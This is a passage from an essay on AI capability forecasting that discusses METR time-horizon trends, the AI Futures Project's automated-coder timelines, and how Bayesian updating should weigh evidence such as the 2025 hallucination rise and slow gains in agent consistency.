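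That extrapolation assumes that no bottleneck slows progress. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

Naam points out that if a benchmark overstates the length of tasks agents can do by a constant factor, correcting for it adds a fixed delay to timelines. Even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings. The 33-fold gap he estimates between the benchmark and real work at OpenAI is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. A gap that keeps growing, as he claims this one does, would push timelines back further.

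Horizons estimated from OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks imply that agents would reach 50% success on month-long tasks around May 2029 if the March-to-October trend continued. The 80% horizon is growing much more slowly and would reach a working month in 2041. That second estimate is too fragile to base a timeline on, because lowering October's success rate on the longer tasks by three percentage points would bring the date forward to early 2031.

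### What forecasters assume about reliability

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when AI companies will have an "automated coder". Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. The update lists a switch to METR's newer task suite as one reason.

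The AI Futures Project explained in its August update that its model uses time horizons to set how much effective compute an automated coder needs, where effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Requiring a longer horizon, or a higher success rate at the same length, therefore makes the forecast date later. On METR's curve, with horizons doubling every four months, cutting the requirement from a working year to a working month would bring the date forward by about 14 months. Raising the required success rate from 80% to 99% would push it back by about 22 months, as much as requiring tasks 42 times as long.

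Adding the full delay for 99% success to the project's forecast would probably count part of that delay twice. An automated coder is defined by which of two options a company would choose, with no required success rate. A company might choose agents that fail often if they were cheap, fast and able to test their own code. The milestone already includes whatever reliability that choice requires.

OpenAI's November report gives some idea of how much a company might value unreliable agents. Researchers were asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 40% of their team's headcount and 30% of its computing power. People's answers to hypothetical questions can differ from their choices, and giving up 40% of a team for three months is much less drastic than laying off every engineer for good. Still, the answers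 suggest a company could approach the automated-coder threshold well before its agents reach 99% success on long tasks.

Past forecasts have been both too fast and too slow. When tdo posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, another commenter in the thread noted that the *AI 2027* curve showed four hours by the end of that year. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its chart that December, fell far short of four hours. Claude Mythos Preview got most of the way there the following May, so the curve was too fast by months rather than years.

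*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the opposite mistake. In January, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast what it would be at the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. She set her median at 24 hours to allow for faster recent growth, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Less than two months into the year, METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, half her median. The measurement was noisy, but by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

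After METR published its Anthropic study in November, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves its successors, would probably come in 2027 "after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him and a sceptic who said that METR's report was "missing too much" because of its redactions. According to the article, even people who worry about extreme risks from AI mostly expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

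### How much an observation should move a forecast

Forecasters who disagree about reliability often cite the same results. A result supports the existence of a limit only as far as it is more likely in a world with a limit than in one without. Here a limit means that errors stop falling, or fall so slowly that the gap between capability and reliability keeps widening. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

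odds of a limit afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the result if there is a limit ÷ chance if there isn't)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that unreliability will limit the usefulness of language models, then sees a result that is twice as likely with such a limit as without one. The odds of a limit rise from 1:4 to 1:2, which is a 33% chance. If a limit would delay transformative AI by five years, the expected delay rises from 12 months to 20. A result that is equally likely either way shouldn't change the forecast, even if it shows current models performing badly.

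The commenter was right to call GPT-5's 25-minute horizon strong evidence against the *AI 2027* curve, because a figure that low was very unlikely if 80% horizons were about to reach four hours. But it was weak evidence about whether reliability faces a lasting limit, because a small increase on the previous best of 20 minutes could easily have happened either way. Anyone who had concluded from those months that progress had plateaued would have had to reverse that view after Claude Mythos Preview.

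Two people can also respond differently to a result because one had already taken it into account. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi says he changed his expectations only slightly after METR's study of Anthropic. He had already inferred rapid acceleration from the companies' statements, and about six weeks before the study, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He thinks people who changed their minds a lot had made a mistake beforehand. That doesn't follow, because someone who reasonably gave acceleration a 30% chance should change their mind a lot when good evidence for it arrives. Zvi is right, though, that the companies' earlier statements and METR's study overlap, so a forecaster shouldn't give both full weight.

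### The 2025 rise in hallucination

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models on questions about people doubled between o1 and o3, but this was weak evidence for a limit even at the time. If models had reached an error floor, the rate would have stopped falling, not doubled, and o1 had already achieved a lower rate on the same test. Training that rewards guessing could have caused the rise even if there were no limit.

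The rise also drew attention because it was surprising. If developers publish 20 comparisons of new models with old ones in a year, and each independently has a 10% chance of showing a large rise for some incidental reason, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. A forecaster can therefore learn little from a rise on one test, unless they had picked out that test in advance.

Suppose, generously, that a rise like this had a 30% chance of happening with a limit and a 20% chance without one. That ratio of 1.5 would raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a limit from 20% to 27%. Later results are evidence against a limit. By late 2026, wrong answers made up a smaller share at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, partly because some models answered more questions correctly, which is easier to explain without a limit. If that record had a 30% chance with a limit and a 75% chance without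 one, the forecaster's estimate would fall from 27% to 13%, below the original 20%.

These probabilities are judgments, and another forecaster could defend different ones, but writing them down shows where forecasters disagree. Anyone who still treats the 2025 rise as strong evidence of a limit has to argue that the rise would have been very unlikely without one. That is hard to defend when the cause is as ordinary as the way training answers are scored.

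### The slow gains in consistency

The slow progress that Rabanser and colleagues found in agents' consistency is better evidence, because people who expect a limit had predicted it. The chance of seeing such slow progress might be 80% if reliability keeps falling behind. But slow progress is also fairly likely without a limit, partly because the Princeton score rates an agent that always fails as consistent. If its chance without a limit is 50%, the likelihood ratio is 1.6. A forecaster who starts with a 20% probability of a limit should then move to about 29%, which raises the average delay from 12 months to 17.

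The finding held when the group added models from mid-2026. This second result came from the same benchmarks and formula, so whatever distorted the first would probably have distorted it too. It deserves much less weight than a similar finding on new tasks with a different measure would. Multiplying by 1.6 again, which would give 39%, would therefore count it too heavily.

The group's finding of weak discrimination may be stronger evidence, because the flaw in the consistency score doesn't explain it. An agent that has started to succeed at difficult tasks has no obvious reason to become worse at judging which attempts worked. A test larger than τ-bench would make this evidence firmer.

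The evidence could be much stronger than either of these if, over several generations of models, the share of tasks solved at least once kept rising while the share solved every time stayed flat. If this pattern had a 70% chance of appearing with a limit and a 15% chance without one, a forecaster would raise the probability of a limit from 20% to 54%, and the average delay would rise from 12 months to 32.
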